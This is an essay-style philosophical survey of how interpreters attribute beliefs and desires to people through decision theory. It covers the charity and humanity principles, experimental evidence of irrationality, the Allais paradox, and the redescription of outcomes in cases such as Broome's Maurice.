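The principles of charity and humanity can lead to different readings of the same choice. Suppose Nora walks out into a downpour with no umbrella. An interpreter who follows charity tries to see her as rational, and so must find a belief or desire that makes this sensible. An interpreter who follows humanity tries to see her as like us, and can say that she was late and forgot the umbrella, because people forget things when they are late.

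### Evidence of irrationality

Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, complained that philosophers used the word "charity" for rules of very different strength. Paul Thagard is a philosopher and Richard Nisbett a psychologist, and they distinguished five:

1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not give special favour to the interpretation that they are.
3. Do not judge people irrational without an empirically justified account of what they are doing when they violate the standards.
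4. Judge them irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
5. Never judge them irrational.

They rejected the last two as obstacles to finding out how people think, and recommended the third. They used "irrational" to mean falling short of the best standards of reasoning currently available, which they expected to keep improving.

Much of Thagard and Nisbett's evidence came from experiments on statistical reasoning. In one, participants thought that a hospital with about 15 births a day was no more likely than one with about 45 to have days with an unusual proportion of boys. In fact, if boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60% of the babies will be boys on about 15% of days at the small hospital and about 7% of days at the large one. In another experiment, people predicted extremely high grades for a student when told only that the student had a very good sense of humour, although they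 didn't believe that humour and grades were closely related. Thagard and Nisbett thought that people give such answers because they use simple rules of thumb instead of statistics. They also cited evidence that training improves people's statistical reasoning, which would be hard to explain if everybody already reasoned perfectly.

Thagard and Nisbett criticised Daniel Dennett, among other philosophers, for holding that we can predict what someone will do from their beliefs and desires only if we assume that they are rational. They replied that we can predict a person's behaviour from a faulty rule if we know that the person uses it. The philosopher Stephen Stich had made a similar objection in "Dennett on Intentional Systems" (1981). In his example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives him too little change. Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, rather than that he is mistaken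 about what a quarter is worth or wants to cheat.

Stich thought that Dennett had to choose between two unattractive positions. If being rational means believing everything that follows from one's beliefs and never contradicting oneself, nobody is rational, and Dennett's theory does not describe the beliefs we ordinarily attribute to people. If Dennett weakens the standard until ordinary people meet it, he must say what the weaker standard is, and his theory no longer rests on rationality in the original sense. Stich suggests, in a passage Thagard and Nisbett quote, that we can comfortably describe people as having beliefs unless their errors are too strange for us to imagine making ourselves. This is close to Grandy's principle, and it makes the limits of interpretation depend on the interpreter as well as the person being interpreted.

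Thagard and Nisbett were more cautious about calling choices irrational than about calling inferences irrational. Many beliefs and desires may lie behind a choice, and one we haven't noticed could always justify it. When people bet badly in experiments, for instance, their defenders say they were playing for amusement or self-esteem rather than money. Thagard and Nisbett accepted that this may sometimes be true, but thought we need not believe it without independent evidence. They also objected that strong charity protects decision theory from criticism more than any theory deserves, and that if we can never find a choice irrational, we can't hope to teach people to choose better.

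Davidson could accept most of the experimental results. To conclude that someone has reasoned badly about the two hospitals, we must assume that they understood the question, wanted to answer it and know what a birth is, which already attributes a good deal of rationality to them. But he couldn't accept the third rule, which lets an interpreter with a well-supported account of someone's errors attribute as many errors as the evidence requires.

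### The ideal counterpart

Buchak describes the difficulty for decision theory as a tension between three claims:

- anyone whom we can't interpret as maximising expected utility is unintelligible;
- actual people are intelligible;
- actual people appear not to maximise expected utility.

We can't easily give up the second, since the point of interpretation is to explain how we make sense of one another. An interpreter who gives up the third and explains away every violation ends up with uninformative interpretations. Buchak therefore relaxes the first, arguing that we make sense of people's preferences as a whole rather than one at a time. If a woman generally gets up at seven to go for a run but occasionally sleeps through her alarm, we still say that she prefers to exercise in the morning.

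In Buchak's proposal, the interpreter takes the person's actual preferences, finds the closest set that obeys all the axioms, and works out credences and utilities from that set. For the runner, the closest set includes a preference to run every morning, so she has this desire even on the mornings when she fails to act on it. Some people's preferences may not be close to any such set, and Buchak accepts that these people are unintelligible and are not acting intentionally.

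Buchak argues that the counterpart's desires are the runner's own because to act is to aim at taking the means to one's ends. People can have this aim without being conscious of it, and they can fail to achieve it, as when a chess player who is trying to win blunders away a queen.

Buchak mentions three ways to understand "closest". The counterpart could be the set of preferences that differs least from the person's actual ones, the set that preserves the values they would endorse when thinking clearly, or the set that best fits other facts about their psychology, such as what they say.

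Counting differences doesn't always give one answer. Nora's circle of tea, coffee and cocoa becomes consistent if we reverse any one of her three preferences, so she has three equally close counterparts, each with a different favourite drink. Repeated choices can break the tie, as they did for Davidson. Suppose she faces each pair ten times and picks tea over coffee nine times, coffee over cocoa nine times, and cocoa over tea six times. If she likes tea best and cocoa least, 1 + 1 + 6 = 8 of her 30 choices were slips. Either of the other two rankings would make 14 of them slips. So the interpreter concludes that tea is her favourite, although she usually chose cocoa over it.

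The three readings can disagree. If the runner oversleeps on four mornings out of seven, then she prefers to stay in bed according to the reading that counts her choices. If she would say in a clear-headed moment that running matters more to her, then on the second reading she prefers to run and usually fails to. Buchak does not choose between them. The second reading seems closer to how we talk about weakness of will, but to apply it an interpreter must already know what she would endorse, and her values are what the interpreter is trying to find out.

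Buchak also admits that the method can't attribute genuinely inconsistent beliefs or desires to anybody, because credences and utilities that come from a consistent set of preferences are always consistent with one another. An interpreter using it can only conclude that the person failed to act on consistent beliefs and desires. She suggests that we could insist that people's real beliefs and desires are consistent, though she finds this less plausible. We could also derive credences from one privileged set of preferences, such as those about small bets, though it is harder to say which preferences should have this privilege for desires. Or, if someone's preferences fall into two groups along a natural line, each with its own consistent counterpart, we could say that the person is of two minds. This would suit a man who is careful with cash and reckless with a credit card, but not one whose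 inconsistencies follow no such line.

### Do people come close enough?

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that people's preferences depart from expected utility too often, and too regularly, for us to use the theory to work out their beliefs and desires. In one of their everyday examples, many people will drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but won't make the same drive to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295, although the saving is the same. An interpreter could say that these shoppers enjoy a saving more when it is a larger share of the price, but Meacham and Weisberg think that if utility includes every bias and impulse, it is just what remains of a preference after we subtract belief.

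In many experiments, people make choices that conflict with expected utility theory. Some choices, like those in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, violate the sure-thing principle or related principles. In preference reversal, people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, then put a higher price on the unlikely large one. Some experiments even lead people to choose a gamble when another gives them at least as good a chance of winning a prize of any given size or larger, and a better chance for some sizes.

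Whether violations follow a pattern matters more than how many there are. If Nora's errors go in different directions, they tend to cancel out over many choices and her preferences become clear, as happened when Davidson pooled his sessions. But when almost everyone departs from the theory in the same direction, collecting more choices makes the departure clearer.

Meacham and Weisberg argue that the claim that people *approximately* maximise expected utility is trivially true if "approximately" is understood loosely enough. For the claim to be interesting, no equally abstract theory should describe people better, and they think that several do, including later versions of prospect theory. They also doubt that the approximate theory adds much to common sense. Everyone already knew that people usually stake more on what they are more confident of. Expected utility theory adds that the stakes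 rise in strict proportion to confidence, and the experiments count against that part.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider decision theory as an account of what beliefs and desires *are*. If its conditions are too demanding for ordinary people, it will produce "false negatives", classifying real beliefs and desires as something else. An interpreter who relaxes the conditions avoids this, but can then infer less about a person's beliefs from their preferences.

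Buchak replies to Meacham and Weisberg that interpretation by decision theory rests on two assumptions, that people aim to be rational when they act and that being rational means maximising expected utility. She says we could keep the first and replace the second with a norm that people come closer to meeting. She defends such a norm, which lets people differ in their attitudes to risk as well as in their beliefs and desires.

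Tversky and Kahneman's participants show how this might work. Suppose that utility equals money, and that the risk function *r* from rank-dependent utility theory multiplies every probability up to one half by 0.7, then rises to 1 for certainty.

| Option | Expected utility | With the risk function |
|---|---|---|
| $400 for certain | 400 | 400 |
| 1/2 chance of $1,000 | 500 | 350 |
| 1/5 chance of $400 | 80 | 56 |
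| 1/10 chance of $1,000 | 100 | 70 |

With the risk function, the certain $400 is better than the even chance of $1,000, and the one-in-ten chance of $1,000 is better than the one-in-five chance of $400. Most participants chose these options. On this account, they cared about certainty and made no mistake.

The reply works less well for the rest of the list. Buchak's norm still requires preferences to be transitive, and still forbids taking a gamble when another is at least as good at every level of prize and better at some. It also doesn't explain the shoppers' choices, unless the interpreter again finds some difference between saving $10 on groceries and saving it on a computer. Buchak says that if people's beliefs and desires depend on how the options are presented, this undermines the interpretive project. She thinks experiments alone cannot tell us which norm is correct, although wide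 divergence from expected utility would be a reason to reconsider it.

### Measuring the distance

Economists can measure how close someone's choices are to being consistent. Sydney Afriat proposed the measure in the early 1970s for people who spend a budget at different prices.

Suppose that on Monday apples cost £1 and pears £2, and Nora buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday apples cost £2 and pears £1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears. She spends £10 each day. At Monday's prices, Tuesday's basket would have cost 4 × £1 + 2 × £2 = £8. She could have bought it and spent the other £2 on more fruit, so if she always wants more fruit, she must prefer Monday's basket. But at Tuesday's prices, Monday's basket would also have cost £8, so by the same reasoning she must prefer Tuesday's.

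Afriat's idea was to count a basket as one she turned down only if it cost no more than some fraction *e* of what she spent:

$$\text{cost of the other basket} \;\leq\; e \times \text{amount spent}$$

With *e* = 1, this is the ordinary test, and Nora fails it. If *e* is 0.9, the limit is £9, and her choices still contradict each other because the £8 baskets fall within it. At 0.8 the limit is exactly £8, so each basket would have used up the whole reduced budget, and we can suppose she likes the two equally. The efficiency index is the highest *e* at which the contradictions disappear, so hers is 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. Roughly speaking, Nora has wasted up to a fifth of her money by her own standards.

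Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman used the index in "Who Is (More) Rational?" (2014), a study of Dutch households. They recruited 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands, and each participant made 25 decisions online. In each decision, the participant divided a budget between two accounts, whose prices varied from one decision to the next. The computer then paid out one of the two accounts, each with an equal chance.

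The average index was 0.881, meaning that the researchers had to shrink the typical participant's budgets by about 12% to remove the contradictions. Simulated participants who chose at random scored much lower. Scores varied widely and were higher on average among younger people, men, and people with more education or income. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth, even after the researchers controlled for various other differences between households. This suggests that the index also reflects something about how well people carry out decisions outside the experiment.

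A high score isn't yet evidence that a person maximises *expected* utility, because the ordinary index tests only whether she ranks baskets consistently in some way. Suppose that instead of fruit, Nora buys units of two accounts, one that pays if a fair coin lands heads and one that pays if it lands tails. At prices of 1 and 2, she buys 2 units of the first and 4 of the second. A single choice can't contradict itself, so her index is 1. But buying 4 and 2 would have given her the same even chance of 4 or 2, for 8 instead of 10. So as long as she wants more money, she did not maximise expected utility, whatever her utilities for money are. If we calculate the index for expected utility instead, she gets 0.8. Choi and colleagues looked for this kind of error by adding a mirror image of each choice to the data, with the accounts and their prices swapped. The mirror image of Nora's choice is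 Tuesday's basket, so the combined data contain the same contradiction as before.

Economists have since developed tests for expected utility itself. In "Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty" (2020), Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou showed how to calculate Afriat's index for expected utility and several of its rivals without assuming a particular shape for the utility function. In "Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization" (2023), Federico Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Kota Saito applied a different measure to three large experiments, including the Dutch one. They found that many people's choices were consistent with maximising some utility function but not expected utility.

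This supports Buchak's reply less than it might seem to, although a weaker norm would fit those people better. In "Ever Since Allais" (2021), Aluma Dembo, Shachar Kariv, Polisson and Quah tested all the axioms together on the same people. Most participants violated independence, the axiom that theories like Buchak's relax, but these violations were small compared with their violations of more basic requirements, such as ranking options consistently and preferring more money to less. Rank-dependent theories keep those requirements, so an interpreter who adopted one would still have to treat most of the distance between these people and their ideal counterparts as error.

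## Can every pattern of choice be made to fit expected utility?

An interpreter who dismisses one of Nora's circular choices as a slip assumes that the tea she picked over coffee is the same outcome as the tea she turned down for cocoa. If they are different outcomes, her choices aren't circular. Splitting one outcome into several, according to circumstances the person may care about, is called redescription. Tversky used it when he suggested that winning nothing feels worse to someone who has turned down a sure $400. Redescription often gives a truer account of what people want, but with no limits on it, an interpreter can make any record of choices fit the theory.

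### Maurice's holidays

The standard example comes from John Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991), and Buchak uses it to introduce the problem. Maurice would rather go sightseeing in Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than go to Rome, because Rome bores him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he doesn't want to be a coward. His utilities would have to satisfy

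$$u(\text{Rome}) > u(\text{mountains}), \quad u(\text{home}) > u(\text{Rome}), \quad u(\text{mountains}) > u(\text{home})$$

and no three numbers do. Yet it would be odd to call any of these choices a slip. Maurice has a reason for each of them, and he would presumably make all three again tomorrow.

His reason for going mountaineering suggests that "home" covers two outcomes he sees differently, because staying at home is cowardly only if he could have gone to the mountains. Once we separate the two outcomes, we can easily find utilities that fit.

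| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, when Rome was on offer | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, when mountaineering was on offer | 0 |

Buchak concludes that an interpreter can't assume there is a correct list of outcomes independent of the person. Among other things, the interpreter is trying to find out how Maurice sees his options.

### Choices that depend on the menu

The economist Amartya Sen collected cases in which adding or removing an option changes which of the others a person takes. In one, a person takes the medium slice of cake when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when offered only the small and the medium. These choices violate a very weak condition, often called contraction consistency, which requires that an option chosen from a larger menu still be chosen from a smaller menu that contains it. Anyone who assigns fixed utilities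 to the slices will obey this condition, since removing the large slice can't make the medium one worse than the small one.

The guest chooses this way out of good manners, always taking the second-largest slice so as not to seem greedy. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, capture this by redescribing the outcomes as "largest slice", "second-largest slice" and "smallest slice". Both choices make sense if the second-largest slice has the highest utility.

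In another of Sen's cases, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea. If the acquaintance had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine, she would have stayed away. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) distinguishes cases like this, in which people learn something from the menu, from cases like the cake, in which people's aims can't be stated without mentioning the menu.

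Their distinction matters because the first kind of case may not need menus in the outcomes. They illustrate it with a restaurant customer invented by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957. Offered steak or fish, the customer orders fish. When the waiter returns to say that frogs' legs and fried snails are also available, the customer switches to steak. In his experience, only good restaurants serve snails, and bad ones ruin steak. Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to him, fish 5 and a ruined steak 0. If his credence that the restaurant can cook steak is 0.4, ordering steak has an expected utility of 4, so he should order fish. If the snails raise that credence to 0.8, the expected utility of steak rises to 8, so he should order steak. Expected utility theory was built to handle this kind of change, in which his beliefs change but his utilities stay the same.

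An interpreter who saw only the two orders would not know any of this. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded more generally that we can't determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Redescription doesn't refute him, because the interpreter had to know about the guest's manners to choose the right description.

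### The Allais lotteries

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous problem for expected utility theory. It involves two choices between lotteries, first *A* or *B*, then *C* or *D*. We can run each lottery by drawing one of a hundred numbered balls. The prizes are in millions of French francs.

| Lottery | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 100 | 100 | 100 |
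| *B* | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| *C* | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| *D* | 500 | 0 | 0 |

So *A* pays 100 million for certain, while *B* gives a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. *C* gives an 11% chance of 100 million, and *D* gives a 10% chance of 500 million. Many people choose *A* over *B* and *D* over *C*. If they maximise expected utility, the first choice implies

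$$u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.89\,u(100) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(100)$ from both sides gives

$$0.11\,u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

The second choice implies

$$0.10\,u(500) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(100) + 0.89\,u(0)$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(0)$ gives

$$0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(100)$$

which contradicts the first result, whatever the utilities are. The table also shows that the choices break Savage's sure-thing principle. The two pairs of lotteries differ only in what balls 12 to 100 pay, and within each pair those balls pay the same.

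Mongin shows from the historical record, in *The Allais paradox*, that Allais was arguing about the "rational man" and not the "real man". Allais thought that a very prudent person who understood probability could reasonably make both choices. One of his arguments was that the 1% chance of getting nothing stands out in *B*, where every other outcome is a win, but hardly matters in *D*, where there is already an 89% chance of getting nothing.

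That argument suggests a redescription. Let the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million be 0, 10 and 12. *A* is then worth 10 and *B* 10.1, while *C* is worth 1.1 and *D* 1.2, so the person should choose *B* and *D*. Now suppose that drawing ball 11 after choosing *B* is so crushing that it counts as a separate outcome, "nothing, with disappointment", with a utility of −20. This lowers the value of *B* to

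$$0.10 \times 12 + 0.89 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-20) = 9.9$$

and leaves the other three alone. *A* now beats *B*, and *D* still beats *C*. The sure-thing principle no longer condemns these choices, because *B* and *D* now have different outcomes on ball 11 and the principle doesn't apply to them.

Baccelli and Mongin object that redescriptions like this are usually incomplete. Someone who draws ball 50 after choosing *D* might be disappointed too, but the interpreter has changed only the one utility that needed changing. They use David Bell's formula, which measures disappointment by how far a prize falls short of the lottery's average payout. Suppose, for example, that utility equals money, minus 1.1 for every million of shortfall.

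| Lottery | Average payout | Expected utility with disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 100 | 100 |
| *B* | 139 | 99.29 |
| *C* | 11 | 0.23 |
| *D* | 50 | 0.50 |

These figures only just give Allais's choices. If we subtract 1 for every million instead, *B* beats *A*, and if we subtract 1.2, *C* beats *D*. An interpreter who applies the formula everywhere therefore takes a risk, since the formula might not have fitted the choices. Baccelli and Mongin point out that even a consistent account doesn't save the sure-thing principle as a rule about money. The disappointment caused by one ball depends on what the other balls would have paid, and the principle forbids this kind of dependence.

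Regret can't explain these choices if a single draw settles both lotteries in a pair. Regret compares a prize with what the other lottery would have paid on the same ball. On balls 1 to 10, choosing *A* or *C* means missing an extra 400 million. On ball 11, choosing *B* or *D* means missing 100 million. On the remaining balls there is nothing to regret. Since the regrets are the same in both pairs, they can't explain why anyone would choose differently between them. But an interpreter can still make the choices fit expected utility by writing "nothing, with regret" in one cell of the table and "nothing, without regret" in another.

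### A recipe for any record of choices

Maurice's fear of cowardice and the guest's manners are believable motives. The following construction does without motives altogether.

Take any record of choices. Whenever the person chose from a menu *M*, replace each option *x* on it by the pair (*x*, *M*), meaning "getting *x* when the menu was *M*". Then set

$$u(x, M) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the person chose } x \text{ from } M \\ 0 & \text{if the person rejected } x \text{ from } M \end{cases}$$

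From every menu, the person chose something with utility 1, and nothing on that menu had a higher utility, so every choice maximised utility. Choices from different menus can't contradict each other, because no pair appears on more than one menu. If the person chose differently from the same menu on two days, we can add the date to the description.

The construction also works for choices under uncertainty. Suppose that the person chose act *f* from menu *M*. We describe each of its possible outcomes as "what *f* leads to in this state, when chosen from *M*" and give all of them utility 1, whatever they are. We give every outcome of the rejected acts utility 0. The expected utility of *f* is then

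$$\sum_j p(S_j) \times 1 = 1$$

and that of each rejected act is 0. The probabilities cancel out of the calculation because they always add up to 1. So the choices fit the formula whatever credences we attribute to the person, including credences on which it is certain to rain every day.

Nora's circular choices among drinks now count as rational. "Tea when the alternative was coffee", "coffee when the alternative was cocoa" and "cocoa when the alternative was tea" each have utility 1, and the three options she turned down have utility 0. We can also fit people's choices between Allais's lotteries without a theory of disappointment, and assign the man who bought the car radio whatever utilities make his purchase fit.

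Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove a more general result, which shows how the theory gradually loses its content. In their framework, the theorist first decides when choosing *x* from one menu counts as the same thing as choosing it from another. If it always does, we have the ordinary theory, which Maurice and the cake-eater violate. If it never does, any choices are consistent, and breaking the theory's conditions becomes "a logical impossibility". Many other theories lie between these extremes. One might distinguish a last apple from an apple in a full bowl but treat all full bowls alike.

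### Preferences that no choice could test

The recipe relies on an interpreter's freedom to say how people compare outcomes they can never choose between. Maurice can choose between Rome and home, but not between "home, when Rome was on offer" and "home, when mountaineering was on offer", because if those were his two options, neither would fit its description. Broome calls a preference practical if the person could face a choice between the two options, and non-practical if they couldn't.

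Decision theory requires both kinds, because its ordering axiom covers every pair of options. So once the interpreter has split an outcome in two, Maurice must either prefer one of the new outcomes or be indifferent between them. His practical preferences among the four outcomes in the table determine which. He prefers home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to home when he could have gone to the mountains. By transitivity, he must prefer staying at home when Rome was on offer to staying at home when mountaineering was. This is a substantial claim about Maurice that could be false. If he tells us that he sees no difference between the two, and we believe him, the redescription fails and his preferences are circular after all.

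If we split his other two options in the same way, we have six outcomes:

| Menu | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome, over mountaineering | Mountaineering, instead of Rome |
| Home or Rome | Home, over Rome | Rome, instead of home |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering, over home | Home, instead of mountaineering |

There are 15 ways to pair these outcomes, and only the three pairs in the rows of the table are choices that Maurice could face. Buchak observes that when outcomes are divided this finely, each appears in at most one practical preference. So practical preferences can't conflict with one another. The other 12 comparisons are non-practical, and the interpreter can fill them in freely. Of the 720 ways to rank the six outcomes without ties, 90 agree with all three of Maurice's choices.

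Splitting outcomes more finely makes Maurice's preferences fit expected utility only if he may prefer one version of a holiday to the other. Suppose we keep all six outcomes but require him to be indifferent between the two versions of each holiday. Then $u(x, M)$ has the same value for every menu on which *x* appears, so we can drop the menu and write $u(x)$. This brings back the three inequalities we started with, which no numbers satisfy. Forbidding the interpreter to split an outcome therefore excludes the same practical preferences as requiring the person to be indifferent between its parts.

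If an interpreter is free to fill in Maurice's non-practical preferences, rather than having to identify facts about him that the interpreter could get wrong, then nothing Maurice does can count against the assumption that he maximises expected utility.

### Is an empty principle a good assumption?

Broome concluded that if every difference between outcomes may count, axioms such as transitivity place no limits on practical preferences. He used this against a view he traced to David Hume. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome 1993) describes an extreme Humean as someone who thinks no preference can be irrational, and a moderate Humean as someone who agrees about single preferences but thinks some *patterns* of preference are irrational. Most decision theorists would like to be moderate. Broome argued that they can't be, because if people may care about any difference, no pattern of practical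 preferences can be criticised.

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends the moderate view by arguing that standard theory assumes a description of the problem that already includes everything relevant to the person. The theory therefore provides no way to judge whether that description is legitimate. This may be enough for someone who is deciding what to do and knows what they care about, but it is less helpful to an interpreter, who has to work out the description along with everything else.

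Decision theorists had worried about this long before Broome. Raiffa complained in 1968 that if we rescue the theory from the Allais paradox in this way, zero is no longer the same as zero. In 1975 Tversky considered redescribing consequences in terms of regret and pointed out that, without constraints, we can always interpret consequences so that the choices satisfy the axioms. Baccelli and Mongin quote his conclusion that "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

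Tversky did not mention interpretation, where some philosophers might think that emptiness is an advantage. An interpreter wants an assumption that holds for everyone they may have to interpret. If no behaviour could violate expected utility theory, they never need to worry that it is false of the person they are interpreting. Meacham and Weisberg's experiments and the Allais paradox would no longer count against it.

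Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, comes close to this position. He accepts that any behaviour can be made to fit the theory as philosophers understand it, and thinks "this is as it should be". For any behaviour, we can imagine someone whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way, and for that person the behaviour is a good means to the goal. Schwarz thinks that much of the dispute is verbal. Economists attach utility to material goods because they want to derive laws of supply and demand, so their theory excludes a great deal and Allais's choices refute it. Philosophers use "utility" in the broader sense of his lecture notes, so they have always taken it for granted that people care about politeness or disappointment as well as cake and money. In his view, nobody should treat a list of material goods as the default description of an outcome.

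Schwarz seems right that the bare formula should leave people's goals open. A theory that ruled out wanting the second-largest slice of cake would be worse at explaining how people get what they want. But he also says that the philosophers' version makes no predictions on its own, and an interpreter who relies on it must add something that does. Lewis's interpreter had a Principle of Charity, which limited the desires that Karl could have, and several philosophers have proposed rules about which differences between outcomes may count. Someone who defends the unrestricted theory as an interpretive assumption has given up both kinds of limit.

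For any record of choices, even one full of forgotten umbrellas and misread labels, we can imagine a person whose only goal is to make exactly those choices. That such a person is possible gives us no reason to think that Nora is one. Buchak asks the defender how to tell someone who is trying to maximise expected utility and making a mistake from someone who is aiming at something else, and what we learn about a person's beliefs and desires if so many incompatible attributions fit. She allows that a defender might avoid the first question by arguing that to act at all is to maximise expected utility. But then an interpreter who says that Nora maximised expected utility by leaving her umbrella at home has told us only that she left it there on purpose.

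## Which differences between outcomes may an interpreter count?

An interpreter who can split outcomes without limit will never find Maurice inconsistent. One who can't split them at all must call him inconsistent, although his reasons for each holiday are easy to follow. Most philosophers want something in between. Buchak compares three rules for when two outcomes count as different:

- John Broome's rule separates two outcomes exactly when the difference between them would make a preference for one of them rational.
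- James Dreier's rule separates them exactly when the person does prefer one to the other.
- Philip Pettit's rule separates them exactly when one has a property that the other lacks and that the person wants or wants to avoid.

### Maurice under each rule

For Maurice, the two outcomes are staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains. Broome would count them as different if staying at home really is cowardly when the mountains are on offer, because cowardice makes the outcome worse and so makes it reasonable to care about the difference. Under Dreier's rule, the interpreter must find out whether Maurice prefers one to the other. Under Pettit's, the interpreter must find out whether Maurice wants to avoid cowardice and sees staying at home as cowardly.

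The rules agree about Maurice as Broome described him, but not about two variations on the story.

| Case | Broome | Dreier | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the mountains is cowardly, and Maurice minds | Split | Split | Split |
| Refusing the mountains is cowardly, but Maurice doesn't mind and chose carelessly | Split | Don't split | Don't split |
| Nothing is cowardly, but Maurice likes refusing places that begin with R | Don't split | Split | Split |

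The careless Maurice is a problem for Broome's rule. An interpreter who knows only his choices, and who thinks it reasonable to mind cowardice, will credit him with a scruple he doesn't have. Dreier himself made this objection, in a passage that Baccelli and Mongin quote. We could interpret someone's preferences as rational by attributing an unusual extra preference to them, but if they don't have it, they may really be violating the axioms.

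The Maurice who cares about initials is also a problem for Broome's rule. Schwarz objects that someone may irrationally prefer one outcome to another, choose it every time and pay extra to get it. Broome's rule gives the two outcomes the same utility, so the person appears to violate expected utility theory by paying. Schwarz thinks it more accurate to say that the person acts exactly in line with their desires, one of which is irrational.

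To apply Broome's rule, an interpreter needs a view about which preferences are reasonable, but doesn't need to know much about Maurice, which is convenient when the interpreter is only beginning to learn about him. The interpreter must also decide what "rational" means. Baccelli and Mongin distinguish a thin sense, in which a preference only has to fit the person's other attitudes, from a thick sense, in which those attitudes must be justifiable too. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake is rational in the thin sense if he cares about politeness, but in the thick sense politeness must also be appropriate at that table. Broome needs the thick sense, because almost any single preference fits some set of attitudes, so the thin sense hardly limits the interpreter.

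Dreier's rule has the opposite difficulty. It depends on a preference that Maurice could never act on, but the interpreter was hoping to work out his preferences from his choices. Dreier proposed asking him. Baccelli and Mongin think this would work for the guest with the cake, but not for someone who has chosen between Allais's lotteries. That person could say they feared regretting their choice, but this doesn't establish that they see "nothing, with regret" and "nothing, without regret" as two separate prizes.

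Baccelli and Mongin doubt that Pettit's rule adds anything to Dreier's, because the properties a person cares about are the reasons for their preferences. But properties are more useful to an interpreter, because Maurice can face cowardice in many kinds of choice and the outcome "home, when mountaineering was on offer" in only one. If he also jumps into a freezing lake on a dare, and owns up to breaking a window that nobody saw him break, the interpreter has evidence about his attitude to cowardice that doesn't come from his holiday choices.

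Baccelli and Mongin prefer Dreier's rule overall, but would use Broome's when asking the person is impractical. This seems sensible for interpretation. We can presume that people care about the differences it is reasonable to care about, until we learn otherwise about a particular person. For example, we have good reason to drop the presumption for a man who repeatedly pays extra to refuse places whose names begin with R.

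### Does decision theory need limits on what people may prefer?

Broome thought that the need to limit which differences count refuted the moderate Humean view discussed in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, that combinations of preferences can be criticised but a single preference cannot. To keep transitivity from becoming empty, a moderate Humean must sometimes forbid us to count Maurice's two versions of staying at home as different outcomes, or else require him to be indifferent between them.

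Broome argued that a Humean can't require indifference or forbid the split. Requiring indifference implies that it would be irrational for Maurice to prefer one version, which is a judgment about a single preference. Forbidding the split makes the same judgment, because it treats a difference that Maurice might care about as one that can't matter. So moderate Humeans must either accept that people may have any pattern of practical preferences, which makes them extreme Humeans in practice, or admit that reason sometimes requires us to prefer one thing to another.

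Dreier (1996), in *Rational Preference*, hoped to avoid this choice because he wanted decision theory to serve as a Humean account of practical rationality. He argued that the axioms still rule out some combinations of preferences when outcomes are finely divided, provided that non-practical preferences are facts about the person. If Maurice prefers home to Rome and Rome to the mountains, he must also prefer the first kind of staying at home, without the cowardice, to mountaineering. He can't face that choice, but he can imagine it. If he finds that he would rather be in the mountains even when nobody could call him a coward for staying at home, he has violated transitivity. We can reach this verdict just by comparing his preferences with one another, without calling any of them irrational.

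Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, grants that people can have such preferences and notes that Savage's theory already relies on acts that nobody could perform, but he doubts that a test based on these preferences excludes enough. In his example, an investor named Herb wants only a good return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of Fiat when it is offered beside Volkswagen but likes it beside Renault. If we split "Fiat" into two outcomes, Herb can prefer "Fiat, offered beside Renault" to both Volkswagen and "Fiat, offered beside Volkswagen". His preferences then pass Dreier's test, although they look as circular as before.

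Herb is a more serious problem for a theory of rationality than for an interpreter. If he really has these feelings, an interpreter who attributes them to him is right, and has also learned that Herb cares about more than returns. An interpreter goes wrong by inventing the feelings to make Herb's choices fit expected utility.

Filipović also discusses Mamou's reply to Broome, that decision theory assumes a complete description of the problem. Maurice can claim that the short list of holidays is complete, or that the longer one is, but not both. Mamou would leave the choice between them to a separate theory, because otherwise we couldn't tell whether someone had reasoned badly or we had described their options badly. Filipović objects that the separate theory faces the same problem. If it accepts whatever matters to Herb, it will accept his two kinds of Fiat. If it rejects some of what matters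 to him, then the limit on his preferences comes from that theory and not from the requirement that a description be complete.

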